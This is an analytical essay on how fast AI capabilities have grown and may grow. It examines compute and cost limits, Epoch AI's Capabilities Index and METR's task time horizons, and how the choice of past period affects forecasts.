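Erdil's forecast has been more accurate about which tasks AI would master first. He expected early success where AI has plenty of data and evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms. He therefore thought scientific reasoning would be easier to automate than perception and movement. OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved more than 100 open mathematics problems fits that order, as does the slower progress in robotics.

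### What drove the last decade

The best reason to expect an equally large change would be that the causes of the last decade's change will continue. The October 2026 version of the 80,000 Hours article names four. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict gaps in enormous amounts of text. The second is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and if the answer is correct, developers adjust the model to produce more reasoning like it. The third is letting models think for longer before they answer, and the fourth is giving them memory and tools so that they can plan and carry out tasks with many steps.

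Some of the gains from these causes cannot be repeated. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 and now uses most of it, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total. AI chips similarly went from a small share of the most advanced chip production to about half. Chips also became roughly ten times faster when developers switched to less precise numbers, but developers can reduce precision only so far.

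Thinking time has grown even faster. OpenAI's o1 could reason usefully for about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The models behind OpenAI's claimed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics produced more than 100 billion tokens. This compares an ordinary answer with an exceptional effort, but another ten-million-fold increase would mean a billion billion tokens for a single problem.

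80,000 Hours answers that new drivers of progress tend to appear as old ones weaken. When progress from pretraining seemed to slow in 2024, reasoning models began to advance quickly. In recent years, a new driver has appeared every year or two, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about every ten years. Researchers look for new methods when the old ones give diminishing returns, so 80,000 Hours expects at least one more driver by 2030. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but all of the recent drivers appeared while computation and the number of researchers were growing fast. If that growth slows, there is no comparable record for predicting how often new drivers will appear.

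### What a repeat would cost

Besiroglu counted his nine or ten factors of ten from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Nine factors of ten in thirteen years is about fivefold growth a year, which over ten years comes to about a ten-millionfold increase. 80,000 Hours gives a slightly lower rate of just over fourfold a year, made up of a 2.5-fold rise in spending, a 1.3-fold improvement in chips, and a 1.3-fold gain from adapting the chips to AI.

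GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. Ten more years of growth from that starting point would lead to these costs:

| Assumption | Growth in computation | Cost of one final run |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' rates continue | 1.8 million-fold | $380 billion |
| Fivefold growth a year, both hardware gains continue | ten million-fold | $2.1 trillion |
| Fivefold growth a year, only the chips improve | ten million-fold | $29 trillion |

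The last figure is roughly a quarter of the world's yearly output. The computers cost more than the run, because a company has to buy them even if it uses them for only a few months. 80,000 Hours estimates that a company would need a $60 billion cluster for a training run of about $6 billion. At the same ratio, even the cheapest run in the table would require $3.8 trillion of equipment. The cost would be higher still if the calculation started from the larger budgets of 2026.

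Chips and power may limit growth before money does. Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel* reports Patel's view that fourfold yearly growth will run out of energy, advanced chip capacity and affordable shares of national income by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. 80,000 Hours explains that once AI uses nearly all of the most advanced chip production, its supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new plants. These plants need lithography machines from a single company, ASML, which might support chip production growing by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips also improving by 30% a year, computation for AI would grow by about half each year. At current chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take at least 40%.

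80,000 Hours estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the number of researchers also stops growing quickly. At the slowest rate, a decade would bring about three years' worth of progress at the old pace. The slowdown also affects Erdil's brain-based estimate. Five years of fourfold annual growth after 2030 would add 20 percentage points to the chance he gives of finding the algorithm, before any discount, while five years of 50% annual growth would add only about eight.

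High revenue could loosen these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC, the main chip manufacturer, invested only $150 billion in the last five years. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier AI companies now earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a 5.5-fold yearly rate so far in 2026. At the 2026 rate, revenue would reach $10 trillion in about two and a half years.

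Erdil (2025) warns against such projections in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published seven weeks after he argued for an equally large change. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but it doubled at most twice more, after inflation, in the next 25 years. Growth therefore did not repeat when measured in doublings, although revenue rose by far more dollars after 2000 than before. Erdil used the chip maker NVIDIA's sales to predict that AI revenue growth would slow by about 30% with each doubling. Growth at AI companies has since accelerated, which so far goes against his forecast, although their revenue is a different series from NVIDIA's sales.

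### Less computation, better algorithms

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that progress per unit of computation is also getting worse. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning (RL) mostly helps models use longer chains of reasoning, and improves answers of a fixed length only a little. Developers pay for training once, but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and adds that benchmarks that ignore cost may not show it. He also notes that RL mainly improves the abilities that companies can check automatically and care enough about to train. Benchmark scores may therefore be a weaker guide to other abilities than they used to be.

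80,000 Hours disputes part of this. It reports that Anthropic's Mythos model scored well above the trend, and that the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. In its view, companies slowed the growth of pretraining because they had found better uses for computation. It also reports that gains spilled over into areas without checkable answers, such as legal reasoning, where o1 improved. These are reasons to doubt that progress has stalled, but they do not reduce the computation that longer reasoning requires.

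A different reply, from *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, is that effective compute would keep growing even if investment stayed at a constant share of the economy. Better algorithms triple it each year and better hardware multiplies it by 1.4, which together give a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. By 80,000 Hours' figures, effective compute has recently grown twelvefold a year. Over a decade, it would grow about two million-fold at the slower rate, compared with about sixty billion-fold at the recent rate. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, a decade at the slower rate would still bring nearly 60% as much progress as a decade at the recent rate.

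That calculation assumes that algorithms will keep improving as fast even if computation grows more slowly. Erdil doubts this because researchers need computation for experiments and many important innovations work only in large models. Slower growth in computation would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress too.

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a similar reply that Erdil made to Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster. Barnett argued that games, language and mathematics had each seen rapid breakthroughs once researchers scaled up the right approach, and that autonomous work could be next. Erdil answered that those breakthroughs relied on billionfold growth in computation, which may be unsustainable.

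### AI doing AI research

Progress could also speed up if AI takes over AI research. Models are already strongest at programming and mathematics, which this research requires. 80,000 Hours thinks that AI systems that are good enough at the research could start a feedback loop that produces three to five years of progress in less than one year. The next decade could then bring far more change than the last, even if chip production grows slowly.

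Erdil gives several reasons for doubt. A researcher's job includes much more than writing code and reasoning about results, so automating it may be about as hard as automating other remote work. The 80,000 Hours article similarly points out that if coding is half of a software engineer's work, doing it ten times faster only about doubles their overall productivity. Even unlimited automated researchers would have to wait for data and for computers to run their experiments.

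Erdil admits that these arguments "are not very strong". He gives a 10% chance that algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few months at some point in the decade after April 2025, while the stock of computation no more than doubles. He expects AI to accelerate growth eventually, but only after it has automated much of the economy, because the world could then produce more chips, power and data as well as more research. The disagreement is largely about whether research speeds up before the rest of the economy or along with it.

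Forecasts for the next decade differ. In April 2025, Erdil gave about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. 80,000 Hours now puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, though it uses a somewhat different standard, defining AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. It expects the current drivers of AI progress to run into limits between about 2028 and 2032, after which progress will slow unless AI itself can keep it going. If that is right, the next ten years would probably bring as much change as the last ten only if a fast period roughly made up for a slow one.

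## Scoring old and new models on one scale

Comparing progress across two periods requires a measure that works in both, and few benchmarks last long enough. Epoch AI found that they tend to saturate within one to three years. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, is typical. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's gain of 67 points, because only 33 were left. The article also found a GPT-4 score for only one of the eight main benchmarks in a recent composite index, and that score belonged to a later version of the model.

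Hard benchmarks can't distinguish between old models, which fail them completely. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT model, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. A test that those two models could attempt would be too easy for recent ones. For example, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, although o3 is the better model.

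Examiners face the same problem when students take different exams. They solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recounts how psychologists developed the method to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test, and argues that AI evaluation lacks such a framework. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI models. Epoch AI uses this approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

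### From scores to abilities

Ho and colleagues began with a table that has a row for each of 179 models and a column for each of 38 benchmarks. (Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index now counts 41 benchmarks.) They had 1,324 scores, so about four in five of the table's 6,802 cells were empty. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because these do little to connect one benchmark with another. Item response theory normally uses the result on each question, but few developers publish those results, so Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on each benchmark.

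They then assumed that each model has one ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. These three numbers determine the score that the model should get on the benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as ability rises above the difficulty and 0% as it falls below.

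The slope determines how quickly that happens. If all the tasks on a benchmark are about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of the others, and scores climb steeply as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

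Under this formula, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, which is about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI.

### Three models and two benchmarks

An invented example shows how the method compares models that have never taken the same test.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | no score |
| Middle model | 80% | 20% |
| New model | no score | 80% |

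If both slopes are 1 and we set the difficulty of the easy benchmark at 0, a model's ability is the natural logarithm of its odds on that benchmark. The old model has odds of 1 to 4, which gives an ability of −1.39, and the middle model has odds of 4 to 1, which gives 1.39.

The middle model connects the two benchmarks. Its odds on the hard one are 1 to 4, so its ability of 1.39 is 1.39 below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 2.77 (with rounding). The new model's odds there are 4 to 1, so its ability is 1.39 above the difficulty, at 4.16. Ability rises by 2.77 from the old model to the middle one, and by the same amount from the middle one to the new one.

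These values also give estimates for the empty cells. The new model should get 98.5% on the easy benchmark, and the old model 1.5% on the hard one. A tester would learn little from either result, which is one reason so many cells in the real table are empty.

But the answer depends on the slopes being equal. If the hard benchmark has a slope of 2, its difficulty is 2.08 and the new model's ability is 2.77. The second step is then half as large as the first, and all four scores fit exactly as well as before. To find out which slope is right, a tester needs a second model with scores on both benchmarks. If that model gets 50% on the easy benchmark, its ability is 0, and it should get about 6% on the hard benchmark if the slope there is 1, or 1.5% if the slope is 2, so whether progress appears to have held steady or halved can depend on a few percentage points on one test.

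### Fitting the real table and fixing the scale

The real table has far more scores than unknowns, and no set of values reproduces every score. Ho and colleagues had a computer start with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjust them to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds.

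The scores don't determine where zero lies or how large a point is, so researchers have to choose both. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the expected scores stay the same. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the difference between those two models, so the index's unit is a fraction of an earlier advance. Differences are meaningful but ratios aren't, as with temperatures in Celsius, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

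Ho and colleagues calculated error bars by moving one model's ability away from its best value until the overall error of the fit grew by 5%. In November 2026 Epoch AI described a switch to a Bayesian model, whose uncertainty estimates it considers better justified. This method produces thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the scores, rather than one best set. A model's ECI is the average of its values across these sets, and its interval covers the middle 90% of those values. The method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so these two have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

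The fitted values reproduce the scores on most benchmarks fairly well. On average, they account for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

### Points per year

A table that Epoch AI published with its estimate of the current trend includes these models:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
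| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none, by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none, by definition |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

From GPT-4 to o1, the best score rose by 16.5 points in 21 months, or between 9 and 10 points a year. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. That is a gain of about 24 points in the 20 months after o1, or roughly 14 a year. By this measure, progress was about one and a half times as fast after o1 as before it.

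The size of the increase is much less certain than it appears from these figures, mainly because GPT-4's value is uncertain. If that value is at the bottom of its interval, the earlier rate was 12.4 points a year and progress has sped up by only about 15%. If it is at the top, the earlier rate was 7.2 points a year and the rate of progress has almost doubled.

Epoch AI's own trend line gives the same 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It gives 6 points a year for models of the older kind. The second figure includes models from as late as February 2025, so the contrast is partly between two kinds of model and not only between two periods. (In another edition, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024.)

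Scores also change between editions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154.0 in that other edition and 153.1 in the source of the table above. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for it and 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but the later table lists them at 162.5 and 161.7. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data together, so new results can change a model's score even if nobody has tested that model again.

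At 14 points a year, a shift of one point equals nearly a month of progress, so comparisons within one edition are safer. The edition used to date the acceleration has GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1 at 142.3. Both scores are slightly lower than in the table, but the gain between them is still 16.5 points. Taking GPT-4's score from that edition and o1's from the later one would overstate the gain by almost half a point.

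### A model generation as the unit

Seventeen points mean little to someone who has never used the index, so Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, was about half a jump better than GPT-4.

Measuring progress in model generations makes the numbers easier to picture, but generations differ in size. Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years from late 2025 and got a gain equal to three jumps from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or two from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Whole version numbers are also unreliable, because OpenAI assigns them as it sees fit. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 and came out 29 months later, while GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 and came out 13 months later. Both steps count as one generation, but the second was almost 30% smaller in points, and the pace during it was about 60% faster.

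The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is harder to measure, and two methods disagree about how it compares with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI compared them in 2025 using the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon grew 36-fold (5.2 doublings) in the first step and 25-fold (4.6 doublings) in the second, so the second step was slightly smaller by this measure. Ho and colleagues found that the second step was considerably larger, with ability rising by about 0.6 units and then by about 1 unit on their original scale. They warn that their values for early models are especially unreliable, so this is weak evidence that the second step was larger. Both methods still suggest that the second step was substantial.

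Many users nevertheless found GPT-5 less impressive than GPT-4 had been. Ho and colleagues suggest this was because OpenAI had released several notable models in between. One of them, o3, came out four months before GPT-5 and has an ECI of 147.1. Users who switched from o3 to GPT-5 saw a gain of three points, an eighth of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while those who had stayed with GPT-4o, which scores about 129, saw most of that jump at once.

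Reviewers also tended to compare GPT-5 with its rivals. Wildeford notes in *GPT-5* that the model did about as well as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and did not beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 can still be large, because the rivals had made most of it too. Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, has an ECI of 146.9.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no model since GPT-4 has led the index for a third as long. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top model changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. When a new best model appears every couple of months, each is only a small improvement on the last, even if the total improvement over a year is larger than before.

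Users' impressions may also reflect things the index omits, such as speed and price. Someone who finds a new model slow may be right to be disappointed, but that disappointment isn't evidence about whether the model can solve harder problems.

### When equal points are equal gains

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This is true only if one accepts the logistic formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which a benchmark score rises in a straight line with ability until it reaches 100%, and it predicted scores left out of the fit about as well as the logistic formula did.

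The two formulas can give the same gains different relative sizes. If the best score on a benchmark goes from 20% to 60% and then to 90%, the logistic formula makes both gains in ability equal, because it uses the odds, which rise sixfold each time. The straight line makes the first gain a third larger than the second. The data do not favour either formula, so they cannot show which comparison is right.

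The scale could be distorted even though a single type of curve fits dozens of benchmarks, some easy and some hard, because each benchmark has its own slope, which can hide a distortion. If someone stretched the upper part of the scale until the distances between recent models doubled, halving the slopes of the hard benchmarks would produce nearly the same expected scores as before. Only benchmarks that cover a wide range of ability, as WeirdML does, could reveal the stretch, because their curves would bend in a way that the formula does not allow.

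A curved rescaling like this never changes which of two models is better, but it can change which of two gains was larger. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, five extra points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose this held throughout and GPT-4 could complete one-minute tasks. GPT-5, which scored 24 points higher, could then complete tasks of about 27 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra, another 17 points higher, could complete tasks of almost five hours. The step to GPT-5 was larger in points, but the step to GPT-6 Astra was about ten times as large in minutes.

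A forecaster who wants to know how long AI can work alone has reason to prefer minutes to points, but the conversion between them is uncertain. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that task lengths extrapolated from ECI scores greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can do in practice. If he is right, the points may still measure progress on benchmarks correctly, but equal gains in points do not multiply the length of real tasks that AI can do by a constant factor.

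### Which benchmarks go in

The index can only reflect abilities that its benchmarks test. To see how much the selection matters, Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks each time. The median estimate of the best models' progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 they found with the full set, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. That range is about 10 to 15 ECI points a year, since 0.84 of their units equals 20 ECI points.

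This is reassuring about the influence of any one benchmark, but less so about the collection as a whole, because every random selection comes from the same pool. Ho and colleagues think their pool probably leans toward fields like mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are far from covering all economically useful work. If AI had improved twice as fast at mathematics as at office work, leaving out a few benchmarks at random would not show it.

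The weight of each subject also depends partly on how researchers divide their tests into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would give the same results roughly twice the weight.

A single number also cannot show that models are good at different things. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better. Adding programming benchmarks would therefore raise Anthropic's scores, and adding image benchmarks would raise Google's. If the lead passes from one company to the other during the period measured, the choice of benchmarks could change the measured pace of progress as well as the ranking.

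Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported a score with those on which none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate they estimated, but splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences of that size. The test would miss any effect that raised scores on both groups. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. To limit the effect of selective reporting, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

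### Thin data at both ends

The connection between old and new models is weakest before 2023. Ho and colleagues used only data from 2023 or later in their main analysis because they had few earlier models. When they included those models, the average rate of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower before 2023, which would explain part of the difference. But as in the example with three models, the estimated gap between old and new models depends on a few shared scores, and an error in one of them shifts all the older models on the scale.

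Frontier models are difficult to score because they are running out of hard tests. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an improvement from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.2 points in ability, while one from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.4 points. Near the top, one more correct answer in a hundred, or one mistake in the answer key, shifts the estimate by almost three months of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI's statistical model allows for random variation in scores, so it produces a wide interval rather than only a point estimate that could be wrong. Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, or more than five months of progress.

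Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for effects such as guessing. A model that scores above 90% on almost every benchmark therefore could not appear until someone tested it on harder ones.

New benchmarks solve this only gradually. When nearly every model fails a test, researchers can tell that it is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. In December 2025 they placed the hardest benchmarks well above the best models, and AI saturated FrontierMath within a year. As models begin to solve part of a new benchmark, Epoch AI can estimate its difficulty better, but each correction can change the scores of models that were tested on it earlier.

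## Measuring progress by task length, and choosing the past period

Most people understand hours of work more easily than ECI points, so METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR's chart of these horizons is perhaps the best-known picture of AI progress. Forecasts based on it differ widely, partly because people extrapolate from different past periods.

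### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the file of commands from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

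The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempt times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, with software that let it use tools, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

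For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the same type of curve as the ECI uses, but with the length of the task in place of an estimated difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope. A computer finds the h and β that make the model's results most likely. The model has a 50% chance of success on a task as long as its horizon. If the horizon is one hour and the slope is 1, the chance is 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour one.

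By this method, GPT-2 has a horizon of two seconds and o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and that models usually finish them several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean, as people often assume, that a model can work alone for two hours. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

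### What an hour measures

The main advantage of measuring tasks in hours is that the measure still works when the tests change. If researchers know how long people take, they can add 20-hour tasks to a set of one-minute tasks and measure them all on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this allows a single trend line across different benchmarks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a common currency for very different tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

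But the length of a task depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held in general, 12 hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

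Growth rates are less sensitive to this problem. If every task length is too high by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could change more if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a bias the post does not rule out.

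Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of 228 METR tasks was for 26 AI models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. So going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR fits its curve assuming that every doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. Even so, its published horizons, after rescaling, almost exactly match Nguyen and Fithian's separate estimates of the models' abilities. The chart seems to be a good record of ability, even where its numbers are less accurate as task lengths.

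A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, although they doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. METR gives no horizon for 99% success, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. This seems too strong given the similar rates of improvement, but even the messiest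 tasks were scored automatically, so they can't show how fast models improve at work that only a person can judge.

Data from real work suggest that the choice between 50% and 80% can matter more than it did in METR's results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that AI agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's curve to the middle of each range, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These figures are rough, since each curve is fitted to two points and most of the horizons lie outside the range of the data. But they are consistent with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly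 from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

### Three start dates

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and calculated how quickly the horizon had been doubling since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024. The last two columns of this table show what would happen if each rate continued from a horizon of 12 hours.

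| Start of period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks | Horizon one year after 12 hours | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 43 hours | about 2 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold | 83 hours | 16 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 209 hours | 11 months |

METR estimates a task length of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A forecaster who starts the reference period in 2024 expects that within a year AI will do tasks that take a month of full-time work (167 hours), while one who starts in 2019 expects tasks of about one working week.

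These projections are only an illustration. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate. The recent doubling times in the table are therefore slightly too short, but correcting them would not close the gap between the rows.

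The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, so growth since 2023 looked faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It could not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, so the 2019 row combines their old estimates with new ones for later models.

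The three periods also overlap, so the average since 2019 includes the fast years after 2024, which hides how much the rate has changed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons that can be used to compare separate periods. From GPT-4 (four minutes, March 2023) to o1 (40 minutes, December 2024), the horizon doubled every 6.3 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6 (12 hours, February 2026), it doubled every 3.4 months, nearly twice as fast.

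But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Progress in the second period was only about 30% faster than in the first if the true figure is 5 hours, and three times as fast if it is 66. Lee is therefore unsure whether the apparent acceleration in the months before his article was real.

### Finding a break in a trend

Epoch AI found a similar change in its index. The best score rose roughly eight points a year before April 2024 and roughly 15 points a year after, which is about 90% faster.

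A researcher can find such a break by trying every possible date. For each date, the researcher fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, usually requiring the two lines to meet, and adds up the squared distances between the lines and the data. The best date has the smallest total.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since nothing stops them from having the same slope. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that progress changed speed. Suppose that ability rises by exactly ten points a year and that yearly measurements are off by up to three points:

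| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Measured ability | 3 | 11 | 19 | 27 | 39 | 51 | 63 |

Two lines that meet in year 3 fit the measurements perfectly, with a slope of 8 points a year before the break and 12 after it. A researcher would report that progress had sped up by 50%, although the true rate never changed. Errors rarely line up this neatly, but a researcher who tries every date is more likely to find one where they do. Errors of three points are realistic for the ECI, where the 90% interval for GPT-4 is more than nine points wide.

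A standard test would exaggerate the evidence for a break because it would treat April 2024 as a date chosen in advance. A fair test has to account for the search for the best date. To do this, the researcher can simulate thousands of data sets with steady progress and errors as large as the real ones, find the best break in each, and count how often it is at least as large as the one in the real data.

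Models released after someone has announced a break are an even better test, because they had no influence on its date. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose by about 16 ECI points a year. The faster rate has therefore continued, which makes it much less likely that the speed-up was just noise. These later scores do little to establish when the speed-up began. Epoch AI's later trend line, for instance, starts with the first reasoning models, five months after April 2024.

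A single jump can also look like a faster rate. If a technology gains ten points a year and once gains an extra ten, a line fitted to the years around the jump will be too steep, even though the old rate returns afterwards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes such a dispute about Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors). Based on Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. But thezvi thinks the scores of newer, unreleased models rule that out. Only data from after a jump can show whether the rate has changed, and there is little of it when the jump is recent.

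### Rules for choosing a period

A forecaster could always use the longest record available. This averages out lucky models and measurement errors, and it leaves little room to pick a convenient start date. But it also averages over causes of progress that have since stopped or that began only recently. For example, training models to reason at length has driven much recent progress, but it was absent for most of the years since 2019.

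A forecaster could instead use a reference period as long as the forecast, so that the last year predicts the next year and the last decade predicts the next decade. This makes sense if the causes of progress change gradually. But a short period contains few models that advanced the frontier. Kwa and colleagues had only seven for 2024 and early 2025, so they put little confidence in the trend since 2024.

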